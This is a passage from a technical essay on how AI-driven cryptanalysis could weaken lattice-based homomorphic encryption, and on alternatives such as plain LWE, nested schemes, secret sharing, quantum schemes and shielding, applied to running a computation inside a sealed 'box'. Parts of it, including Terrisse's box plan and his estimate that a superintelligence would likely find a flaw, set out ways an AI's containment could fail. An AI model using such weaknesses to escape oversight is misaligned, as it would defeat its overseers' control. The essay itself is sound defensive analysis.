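For Ring-LWE schemes, doubling the ring degree is enough to offset every change down to the first subexponential row. Ring degrees are powers of two, so doubling is the smallest available increase, and it gives more security than necessary. Ciphertexts double in size, but each one can also hold twice as many values, so the computation per value hardly changes. An operator can instead keep the degree and use the 256-bit column of the 2024 tables, but this allows fewer multiplications between bootstraps. Withstanding both an exponent of 0.2 and a halved block size would require n to be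 about 2.2 times as large.

FHE parameter sets in use don't match the first row exactly, because their ratings include overhead. In the earlier example with an 881-bit modulus, 93 bits come from the sieve and 35 from overhead under the 2018 cost model. If the overhead stayed the same, an exponent of 0.2 would leave that set with 99 bits instead of 88, and a halved block size would leave 82 instead of 64.

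The last two rows show that the words "subexponential" and "quasi-polynomial" reveal little about security at a fixed key size. The quasi-polynomial method's running time grows more slowly in the long run, but here it leaves 77 bits, while the subexponential method 2^√β leaves 21. Exact SVP is NP-hard, so a quasi-polynomial algorithm that solved it on every lattice would solve every problem in NP in quasi-polynomial time, which would astonish most complexity theorists. But the attacker only needs a method that works on the fairly random blocks inside BKZ, and NP-hardness does not rule that out.

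A quasi-polynomial attack might also bypass BKZ and depend directly on n, as Anthropic's algorithm for structured lattices does. Suppose an attack takes n^(c · log n) steps, whatever the modulus. For degree 32,768:

- With c = 1/2, the attack takes 2^112.5 steps, and doubling the degree restores 128 bits.
- With c = 1/4, it takes 2^56 steps. Restoring 128 bits needs a degree of about 6.5 million, and a ciphertext of 7 megabytes grows to about 1.4 gigabytes.
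- With c = 1/10, it takes 2^22.5 steps, and the degree would have to be about 60 billion.

The middle case might still be practical for a short and very important computation. The last is impractical for anybody, and so is defending against a polynomial-time attack that takes n^4 steps, which would require n above four billion.

The most important boundary is between attacks whose running time rises steeply with the dimension and attacks whose running time rises about as slowly as the honest user's own work. Larger keys can make up for a big loss of security to the first kind, even if the attack is subexponential, but not to the second. For a box, the operator has to choose the larger keys before anyone finds the attack.

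### What insight cannot supply

A classical attack that is fast enough for existing computers can be used as soon as someone invents it, but a quantum attack must also wait for a quantum computer that can run it. Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers* puts the largest current quantum computers at a few thousand error-prone qubits. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) notes that the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15.

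How much a quantum computer would help an attacker depends on the algorithm it runs. The 113-bit figure in the table is for a sieve running on a quantum computer with an enormous quantum memory. If that computer performed a million error-corrected operations a second, the attack would take more than 10^20 years. Quantum searches also lose much of their advantage when attackers divide them among many machines, so this sieve is no practical reason to enlarge keys. A polynomial-time quantum algorithm that needed 2^40 operations, however, would finish on the same computer in 13 days.

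Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) notes that quantum attacks on lattices seem to need far more qubits than attacks on RSA. FHE raises the requirement further because it uses very large numbers. If an algorithm had to hold one ring element of degree 32,768 in superposition, it would need about 28 million error-corrected qubits, thousands of times more than Shor's algorithm needs for a 2,048-bit RSA key.

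But better algorithms also reduce the number of qubits an attack needs. In 2019 researchers estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million noisy qubits. By 2025 Craig Gidney had reduced the estimate to under a million, assuming the same hardware. An AI system that could find a quantum attack on LWE could presumably also reduce the number of qubits the attack needs, and it might help engineers design the computer. Building and cooling the computer would still take time, even with a perfect design.

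Anthropic's attack on structured lattices is still far from practical. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist who helped design the first FHE schemes based on plain LWE, told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers "larger than the Earth".

Physics also limits classical attackers, but that limit may not be enough to protect 128-bit security. An ordinary computer must use at least 3 × 10^−21 joules or so to erase a bit at room temperature. Erasing 2^128 bits at this limit would take about 10^18 joules, which the world now uses in about half a day. An actual attack would need much more energy, because today's chips are far less efficient than the limit allows and each operation erases many bits. A civilisation with far better computers might still meet that requirement without finding a new attack. Erasing 2^256 bits would take more energy than a trillion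 stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. Reversible computers could avoid this limit in principle, although nobody has built a useful one.

### Why plain LWE might last, and why it might not

The usual argument that lattice assumptions will last starts from their record. Plain LWE has survived 21 years of attempts to break it, and lattice reduction is even older. TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* describes a 2024 panel at which the cryptographer Tal Rabin called assumptions "a social belief system", in which trust grows the longer a scheme survives. Craig Gentry, who designed the first FHE scheme, said the error in Chen's paper had made him more optimistic because it meant there was still no viable attack.

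The value of the record depends on how much work went into it. Schneier wrote in 2024 that lattice schemes had not been analyzed nearly enough to justify confidence, and in a later essay that quantum attacks had been studied much less than classical ones. If a hundred people had worked full time on attacking LWE since 2005, which is a generous assumption, they would have done about 2,100 person-years of work. Ten thousand copies of a model working at the speed of a human researcher would match that in under three months. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000 in computing, so a company with $100 million could make a thousand attempts of that size.

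This weakens the argument from age, but it could also supply much better evidence. If the best models search for attacks on plain LWE for several years and find nothing, that record will reflect far more effort than all human work to date. Vaikuntanathan told NPR that attempts by people with the best AI models are the only thing that would make cryptographers trust their schemes more. However, ten thousand copies of one model would provide weaker evidence than ten thousand independent researchers, because the copies tend to share the same blind spots. Mythos's first response on AES, for example, was that nobody could improve on the known attacks. Negative results from different companies' models would be stronger evidence.

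The worst-case reductions are a second reason for confidence. They hold however intelligent the attacker is, but they don't rule out any of the scenarios in the sensitivity table. Lower bounds for restricted models are closer to what designers need, such as the proof that one broad class of classical sieves cannot achieve a running-time exponent below 0.292. A capable attacker could also use such a bound to decide which methods to stop trying.

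Claims about known attacks give an operator little evidence about the next twenty years. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quotes a 29 June defence of ML-KEM on the grounds that no known attack used the module structure to beat ordinary lattice reduction at ML-KEM's parameters, and that Module-LWE had a worst-case reduction. Both points are still correct after Anthropic's algorithm, but they would also be correct the day before a practical break. Even well-studied methods can surprise experts. When two researchers greatly improved the 41-year-old LLL algorithm in 2023, Chris Peikert told Quanta Magazine that it was nice to see there were still surprises to find.

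Defenders have the same AI tools as attackers, at least while AI companies share them. They can use these tools to check proofs, test proposed attacks and look for better lower bounds. *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, discusses the 2026 hardness results for the closest vector problem.

A proof that LWE itself is hard would be a much bigger advance, but it faces a known obstacle. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that a broad class of techniques cannot prove strong lower bounds on circuits if secure pseudorandom functions exist. Cryptographers can build such functions from LWE, so if LWE is hard enough, these techniques cannot prove that it is. A superhuman mathematician might get around this obstacle, which would help defenders more than any search for attacks. Nobody knows whether a proof of hardness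 is easier to find than an attack.

Defenders also can't protect encrypted traffic that has already been recorded, even if they find an attack first. An attacker who finds one first can keep quiet about it. IBM's designers and the NSA knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for attacking ciphers, in 1974 but kept it secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it around 1990.

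The gap between private and public knowledge matters again. CryptoPotato reports that Aaronson was "virtually certain" that OpenAI, Anthropic or both had unpublished breakthroughs in cryptography, and the NSA soon confirmed in its announcement of 2 December that companies had reported some. Secrets probably will not last sixteen years when several companies have similar models, because one of them will find the same attack and publish it. But a few months may be enough for someone who already holds a recording to decrypt it on a private computer, which leaves no trace for the operator to notice.

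### Forecasts and stated odds

Few people have put numbers on this. Christiano and a commenter compared estimates in the discussion of his 2010 proposal. One put the chance that "provably secure" homomorphic encryption exists, given that P ≠ NP, at around 0.75, and considered that very high. The other was more confident that P ≠ NP but said they were significantly less confident about homomorphic encryption. A third participant warned that "provable security" has a technical meaning. Cryptographers normally use it for a scheme with a reduction from some assumption, while the exchange was about schemes that nobody can break because the underlying problem is hard.

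The 0.75 estimate covers homomorphic encryption of any kind, so on the same view the chance for LWE can be no higher. The first FHE schemes from plain LWE appeared in 2011. Attackers have since broken one of the ideal-lattice schemes that existed in 2010, so someone at that time could have been right that a secure scheme exists and still have chosen one that was later broken.

Cong Ling's message of 30 July 2026, which Saarinen reproduces, includes a worst case in which AI breaks every cryptosystem that people have designed. Ling said one can imagine this but did not estimate how likely it is. His evidence was his own group's work on HAWK, where AI had outpaced them twice. That shows that AI can reach a result before people who are close to it, but not that every scheme can be broken. In one of the two cases, AI helped refute an attack.

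Saarinen is more optimistic. He concludes in his talk that "AI can't find bugs that aren't there" and that security therefore improves. This is a good argument about software, where developers can repair each bug and eventually run out of serious ones. For LWE, no one knows whether there is a bug to find, and if the bug is a fast general algorithm, it can't be repaired. Saarinen also expects that defending against AI cryptanalysis will require new theory and security proofs, some of them too complex for any human to understand. An operator who relied on such a proof would have to trust the program that checked it, and people would still have to confirm that the theorem applied to the deployed scheme.

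Vaikuntanathan, whom Knodel quotes, thinks cryptography "cannot depend solely on the hope that our existing assumptions survive AI". He wants much more money and effort to go into attacking today's assumptions and finding sturdier ones.

Buterin made the most specific forecast. According to CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI Could Weaken Crypto Security in 2 Years*, he wrote on 8 October 2026 that there was a "good chance" that the next two years of AI mathematics would seriously weaken the concrete security of lattices. He argued that if AI packs fifty years of mathematics into two, the result could plausibly include an improvement as large as the step from naive factoring to the number field sieve. He pointed out that RSA keys now need nearly 400 bytes instead of 64, and asked whether there might be a similar improvement against lattices that people are not clever enough to find. He advised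 anyone who uses lattice-based public-key encryption to choose larger parameters.

The history of factoring helps estimate the effect of such a loss. A 512-bit (64-byte) RSA key would provide 128 bits of security if the best attack were still John Pollard's 1975 method, which takes about the fourth root of the number in steps. The asymptotic formula for the number field sieve gives only about 2^64 steps at that size, and a team factored a 512-bit challenge number in 1999. The improvement therefore halved the security level, as in the table's row for a halved dimension. RSA now needs 3,072 bits for 128-bit security, six times as many rather than twice as many, because the number field sieve is subexponential.

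If the same happened to lattices, and the block size had to grow sixfold, n would have to be about four times as large. Ring-based FHE could do this by doubling the degree twice. A single encrypted bit in GSW would grow to about 1.3 gigabytes, which would make a plain LWE box for any large program even less practical.

Buterin made his forecast almost eight weeks before Anthropic released its lattice papers. Those papers don't yet count as the kind of hit he described, because his forecast was about concrete security. His analogy also assumes that lattices have an undiscovered equivalent of the number field sieve. In factoring, people took about fifteen years to get from Pollard's method to the number field sieve, and in the more than thirty years since, they haven't found a classical algorithm with a better exponent.

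## Ways to depend less on lattice hardness

Ryan advises companies that use ML-KEM to do nothing for now, because a rushed change of keys or algorithms is more likely to expose their data than Anthropic's attack is. They can switch later if the standards change. The operator of a box can't protect an already recorded run by switching later, so they have to add any extra protection before the run starts.

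### Larger rings and higher ranks

Using larger parameters is the precaution that adds the least overhead. Most of the work in ring-based FHE is polynomial multiplication, which takes about n log n operations. Doubling the ring degree from 32,768 to 65,536 with the same modulus multiplies the work by 2 · 16/15, or about 2.13, and doubles the size of ciphertexts and evaluation keys. A program that fills the extra space in each ciphertext takes only about 7% longer per value, but one that has to run one small step at a time can't use that space and takes about 2.13 times as long. If the operator also doubles the number of bits in the modulus to fit in more multiplications between bootstraps, each operation takes over four times as long and security hardly changes.

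This precaution works well against ordinary lattice reduction but poorly against Anthropic's quantum algorithm, which slows down much more when the module rank rises. An FHE designer could use a higher rank, as ML-KEM does, by replacing one ring of degree 32,768 with a rank-4 module over a ring of degree 8,192. The total dimension would stay the same, so the known attacks would be no easier. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time would triple if it grows in proportion to the rank, or increase twelvefold if it grows with the square of the rank.

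But a ciphertext would then hold a quarter as many values. Multiplying two ciphertexts would produce 15 polynomials instead of 3, and the evaluation key used to reduce that number would be about six times larger. Higher rank still adds much less overhead than giving up rings altogether.

### The price of plain LWE

Plain LWE removes the ring structure, and FHE schemes based on it have existed since 2011, but multiplication requires very large evaluation keys. In the toy scheme, multiplying two ciphertexts of three numbers each gave a ciphertext of six, which the evaluation keys then shrank. In dimension 4,096, the product has about 8.4 million numbers. With a 106-bit modulus, and with each number split into bits to limit the noise, the plain LWE form of BGV needs about 48 terabytes of evaluation keys. The ring version needs 11.5 megabytes, because multiplying two polynomials in the secret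 gives a single polynomial.

Nearly all of the 48 terabytes consists of random coefficients, which the machine can regenerate from a short seed, so the operator only has to store about 12 gigabytes. The machine then has to regenerate a large part of the 48 terabytes for every multiplication.

GSW avoids these keys. Multiplying a running result by a series of fresh GSW ciphertexts adds a modest amount of noise at each step instead of multiplying the existing noise. In 2014 Zvika Brakerski and Vinod Vaikuntanathan used this to build FHE from plain LWE with a modulus-to-noise ratio polynomial in n. Their scheme avoids rings and needs a weaker assumption than BGV, which uses a huge modulus.

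It is still very slow. A direct plain LWE version of TFHE's bootstrapping, with n = 1,024 and a 26-bit modulus, works roughly like this:

1. Keep a lookup table of 1,024 encrypted entries. Each is a short LWE ciphertext of 3.3 kilobytes.
2. For each of the 1,024 bits of the secret key, rotate the table by a public amount if the bit is 1. The machine doesn't know the bit, so it uses a GSW encryption of it to choose between the rotated and unrotated tables.
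3. Read the first entry of the table, which encrypts the original bit with fresh noise.

Each choice takes about 27 million operations for each table entry, so the whole procedure takes about 3 × 10^13. The ring version packs the table into one polynomial and needs about 75,000 times fewer operations. Without rings, the GSW encryptions of the key bits take up 91 gigabytes, and a box that performs 10^20 operations a second could evaluate about 3.5 million logic gates a second, fewer than a 1980s home computer could. In 2014 Jacob Alperin-Sheriff and Chris Peikert found a way to use several much smaller tables, which should reduce the work considerably, but no such improvement is likely to make up a factor of 75,000.

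Avoiding rings adds far less overhead for key exchange. FrodoKEM is an alternative to ML-KEM that uses plain LWE. *Security Considerations for FrodoKEM* (Longa, Bos and colleagues, 2026) reports that ISO, the international standards body, adopted FrodoKEM in June 2026.

| Scheme | Public key, in bytes | Ciphertext, in bytes | Estimated security, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrodoKEM-640 | 9,616 | 9,752 | 149.8 |
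| FrodoKEM-976 | 15,632 | 15,792 | 212.6 |
| FrodoKEM-1344 | 21,520 | 21,696 | 266.8 |

ML-KEM-768, the closest match for FrodoKEM-976, has a public key of 1,184 bytes and a ciphertext of 1,088 bytes. FrodoKEM-976's are 13 to 15 times as large, but most internet connections could handle them. NIST praised FrodoKEM's cautious design but rejected it because of its performance, while the German, French and Dutch security agencies recommend it. The ISO standard leaves out FrodoKEM-640, which Longa and colleagues advise against for data that must stay secret for long.

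FrodoKEM never multiplies two ciphertexts, which is the step that makes plain LWE so inefficient for FHE. An operator can use FrodoKEM to protect messages to and from the box, but not the computation inside.

### Combining two schemes

Anthropic and CIRG both recommend hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. This is easy for key exchange. Two computers run both FrodoKEM and an older method, get a secret from each, and hash the two together to produce the final key. Computing the hash requires both secrets, so an attacker must break both methods to get the key.

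Computing on encrypted data is harder to split between schemes. Suppose an operator writes each value as a sum of two random-looking parts and encrypts the parts under different schemes. The machine can add values by adding the parts separately. But the product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) contains the terms x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, which neither scheme can compute because each term multiplies a part encrypted under one scheme by a part encrypted under the other.

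Nesting two schemes does keep the program hidden if only one of them breaks. The operator encrypts the program under one scheme, then encrypts those ciphertexts under a second. The machine uses the outer scheme to run the inner scheme's evaluation procedure without removing either layer of encryption. Breaking the outer scheme exposes only the inner ciphertexts, and the outer scheme still hides those if the inner one breaks. But the slowdowns multiply. If each layer slows computation by a factor of between a thousand and a million, one second of ordinary computing would take between 12 days and 32,000 years.

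Nesting two schemes protects against a failure of lattices only if one of them doesn't use lattices. Putting Ring-LWE inside plain LWE would be little safer than using plain LWE alone, because a fast general algorithm for plain LWE would also break Ring-LWE at the same parameters.

The operator can easily protect the FHE ciphertexts in transit to the machine by encrypting them again with a one-time pad and delivering the pad by hand. Anyone who intercepts the files then learns nothing about their contents, even if LWE is broken. The machine has to remove the pad before it can compute, so this doesn't protect its memory or its emissions.

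### FHE without noisy lattices

Few candidates exist for a layer that doesn't rely on lattices. Codes are an obvious place to look because several established encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of correcting errors in random codes. The basic problem is LWE with q = 2, where each equation is wrong with some fixed probability. Andrej Bogdanov and Chin Ho Lee proposed a homomorphic scheme based on codes in 2011, but others soon broke it.

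In 2013 Brakerski showed that the problem was more general. Suppose decryption is a linear function of the key that gives the wrong bit 10% of the time. Without homomorphic operations this can be secure, because the errors prevent an attacker from finding the key by Gaussian elimination. Now suppose the scheme can compute a majority vote under encryption. An attacker encrypts the same known bit several hundred times and computes the majority of the ciphertexts. The result almost never decrypts wrongly, so it gives a linear equation in the key that is almost certainly exact. With enough of these equations, the attacker can solve for the key. LWE-based FHE avoids this attack because its decryption ends with a rounding or parity step, which isn't linear.

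In 2024 Henry Corrigan-Gibbs, Alexandra Henzinger, Yael Kalai and Vinod Vaikuntanathan found a way to compute on encrypted data based on a code problem with sparse equations. It supports only a few multiplications, so it is not full FHE. It also needs a simple scheme for encrypted addition, which they build from older assumptions such as Diffie–Hellman. A quantum computer would break those assumptions, so the method does not protect against quantum attacks.

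FHE over the integers, introduced in 2010, hides data in numbers close to multiples of a secret integer p. Jung Hee Cheon and Damien Stehlé showed in 2015 that its underlying problem is at least as hard as LWE for suitable parameters, so an algorithm for LWE would not automatically break it. But the best attacks still use lattice reduction, so a better reduction algorithm would also weaken it. Some efficient versions publish an exact multiple of p, which Shor's algorithm could factor.

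Slides by Brakerski from 2022, available from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, list only one known way to get FHE without noisy lattices. It uses obfuscation, and the slides call it very indirect. Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that anyone can run it but nobody can see how it works. The construction goes as follows:

1. Encrypt each bit with an ordinary public-key scheme that does not use lattices.
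2. Write a small program that contains the secret key. It takes two ciphertexts, decrypts them, computes one logic gate and encrypts the answer.
3. Obfuscate this program and give it to the machine, which runs it once for every gate.

No noise builds up, so bootstrapping is unnecessary. However, the secret key is inside the machine, and only the obfuscation protects it.

Perfect obfuscation would reveal nothing about a program beyond its outputs, but a 2001 result proved it impossible in general, so researchers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). *Obfuscation* (Buterin, 2026) explains that iO requires only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that compute the same function. This is enough for the construction above if the encryption scheme has some additional properties.

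In 2022 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built iO without LWE. One of their assumptions concerns elliptic curves, which Shor's algorithm breaks, so their construction is secure only until someone has a large quantum computer. It is also far too slow to use. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin (2026) estimates that the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer construction, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions. It also runs lattice-based FHE internally, so it can't serve as a fallback if lattice assumptions fail.

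The Block reports that after Anthropic's release, Buterin called for other ways to compute on encrypted data, "at least as a backup". According to CryptoPotato, his idea is to hide logic gates inside a mathematical object of around a gigabyte, and to hide many computations together so that they conceal one another. He accepts such a large program because its inputs and outputs stay small. He named two existing approaches, local mixing and tensor-product obfuscation.

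Local mixing starts with a circuit and repeatedly replaces a few neighbouring gates with a random group of gates that computes the same function. The hope is that after enough replacements, nothing of the original design remains visible. Its security depends on new conjectures about random circuits, which have received far less scrutiny than LWE. Buterin's own history of the subject begins with decades in which programmers shuffled code to hide its logic and attackers regularly undid the shuffling. His proposal is best seen as a direction for research. An AI system has already found a theoretical shortcut for solving some versions of Ring-LWE, which cryptographers have studied since 2010, so a newer and less studied replacement is unlikely to be safer.

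### Secrecy that needs no hard problem

A single machine can't compute on classical ciphertexts with perfect secrecy and still return short answers. For example, suppose the machine has a public table of a million bits and must look up one entry from its encrypted position. Under perfect secrecy, everything the machine receives fits every possible position equally well, each with a different secret key. Decrypting its reply with the key for any position must therefore give the entry at that position. The reply must then contain the whole table, so it is at least a million bits long.

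In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson showed how a group of machines can compute any function while no small subset of them learns anything. The simplest case uses three machines and arithmetic modulo 101. To share the number 7, the operator picks a random slope, say 20, and gives the machines the values of 7 + 20x at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 27, 47 and 67. To share the number 5 with slope 30, the operator gives them 35, 65 and 95.

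The number 27 alone gives no information about the secret, because for every possible secret exactly one slope gives 27. No amount of computing power or insight can recover the secret from that number. Two machines can combine their numbers to draw the line and read off the secret, 7.

To add, each machine adds its two shares. To multiply, each machine multiplies its two shares, which gives 36, 25 and 2. These lie on a parabola whose value at zero is 3·36 − 3·25 + 2 = 35, the product of 7 and 5. Before continuing, the machines have to turn the parabola back into a straight line. To do this, each splits its result into three new shares, sends one to each of the others, and combines what it receives using the same weights 3, −3 and 1.

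For a box, this replaces the argument about emissions with a stronger one. Everything one machine emits depends on its shares, the messages it receives and physical noise, and their combined distribution is the same whatever program is running. But an observer with two antennas can record two of the three machines and recover everything, even if the machines don't cooperate. With 101 machines, the operator can make recordings of any 50 useless, but each multiplication then takes about 10,000 messages.

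The links between machines also need protection, and ordinary encryption would bring back a hardness assumption. One-time pads avoid this. With three machines and 64-bit numbers, each multiplication uses 48 bytes of pad, so 10^15 multiplications use 48 petabytes. Operators who trust AES can generate the random numbers from short keys instead. In 2016 Toshinori Araki and colleagues used a three-machine protocol of this type to evaluate over seven billion AND gates a second on a small cluster. That is far faster than FHE, and the protocol relies on AES but not on lattices.

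*Does FHE deserve this much attention?* notes that many blockchain systems built on FHE already depend on a committee of machines to hold the keys and decrypt results. The secrecy of a box with such a committee therefore already depends on too few members colluding to decrypt its contents. If the operator can find three well-separated sites and prevent anyone from recording two of them, secret sharing seems better than FHE on both speed and secrecy. It also suits an operator who worries more about future cryptanalysis than about present spies. Regularly replacing the shares with new ones also helps, because an observer can't combine one machine's old share with another's new one.

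### Perfect secrecy on a quantum computer

In his 2023 plan for a box, Lysandre Terrisse wanted to achieve perfect secrecy using a single quantum computer. He planned to use a 2013 scheme by Min Liang, write programs in a standard quantum language and check the proof of secrecy with the proof assistant Coq. Programs would run at most three times slower than normal.

Liang's scheme uses the quantum one-time pad. For each qubit, the operator tosses two coins. One decides whether to flip the qubit's value, and the other whether to flip its phase. To anyone without the coin results, the qubit looks completely random. Some quantum gates change the pad in a simple way. The Hadamard gate, for example, swaps the roles of the two coins, and the operator can keep track of that without telling the machine. Gates of this kind aren't enough, because a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit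 made from them alone.

The T gate, which turns the phase by an eighth of a turn, completes the set. If the pad has flipped the qubit's value, the T gate turns the phase the wrong way, and correcting it requires an extra gate that depends on the secret coin. Evaluation in Liang's fully homomorphic scheme therefore uses the secret key. This is a serious problem for Terrisse's plan, which treats evaluation as the safe step because it handles only encrypted material. An observer who records which gates the machine applies may learn part of the key.

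Better engineering can't fix this. Li Yu, Carlos Pérez-Delgado and Joseph Fitzsimons proved in 2014 that fully homomorphic encryption that has perfect secrecy and always gives the right answer needs exponential overhead, even on a quantum computer. Ching-Yi Lai and Kai-Min Chung later ruled out efficient schemes that allow a tiny leak as well. Terrisse thought a superintelligence would have around a 95% chance of finding a flaw, even if thousands of cryptographers had approved the finished box.

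These theorems assume that the operator doesn't communicate with the machine during the computation. Broadbent, Fitzsimons and Kashefi showed in 2009 that perfect secrecy is possible if the operator takes part. The operator sends the machine randomly rotated qubits and instructions for measuring each one, adjusting later instructions to earlier results. This reveals only an upper limit on the size of the computation. But the operator's own device has to keep pace with the machine for the whole run, and it handles the secret rotations unencrypted, so its emissions now need protecting. Also, no existing quantum computer could run a large AI system.

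### Shielding and deletion

Physical measures can keep ciphertexts away from an attacker who can solve the underlying lattice problem, though they don't make the problem any harder. A good shielded room cuts the power of radio signals by a factor of about 10^10. Batteries can hide the power draw, and a large tank of cooling water smooths out changes in heat. The operator can also keep the evaluation keys private, even though the security definition treats them as public.

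Slow leaks aren't very useful to an observer because FHE ciphertexts are so large. To read one ciphertext at ring degree 32,768, an observer needs perhaps the leading 20 bits of each of its 65,536 coefficients. At one bit a second, that takes about 15 days, and the machine would have to hold the ciphertext still or repeat it throughout. The observer also has to capture enough of the keys to attack. Someone who copies the memory gets everything at once, so guards and locks matter at least as much as the metal walls.

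Shielding has often been incomplete. After Bell Labs discovered that the 131-B2 leaked signals, its engineers tried several ways to suppress them, but the US Army still ended up telling users to control the area within about 30 metres of the machine. The 131-B2 leaked plaintext, whereas signals leaked from a box carry only ciphertexts, so an observer learns nothing unless both the shielding and the encryption fail.

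After a run, the operator should destroy the machine's memory, the evaluation keys, and any backups so that nobody can steal the ciphertexts later. This doesn't protect against a recording somebody has already made. Destroying only the secret key accomplishes little, because an attacker who can solve LWE can compute it from the evaluation keys.

Quantum mechanics offers a way to check for copies. James Bartusek and Dakshita Khurana showed in 2023 how to add certified deletion to many kinds of encryption, including FHE. Part of each ciphertext consists of qubits, which nobody can copy perfectly. After the computation, the machine measures the qubits in a way that destroys the message, then sends the results to the operator as a certificate. If the certificate is valid, even an attacker who later gains unlimited computing power can't recover the message.

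LWE would then have to hold only until the deletion, not for decades afterwards. An attacker who could break it during the run would still succeed. The qubits would also have to stay intact for the entire computation, and today's quantum computers can't keep them intact that long for any program worth running in a box.
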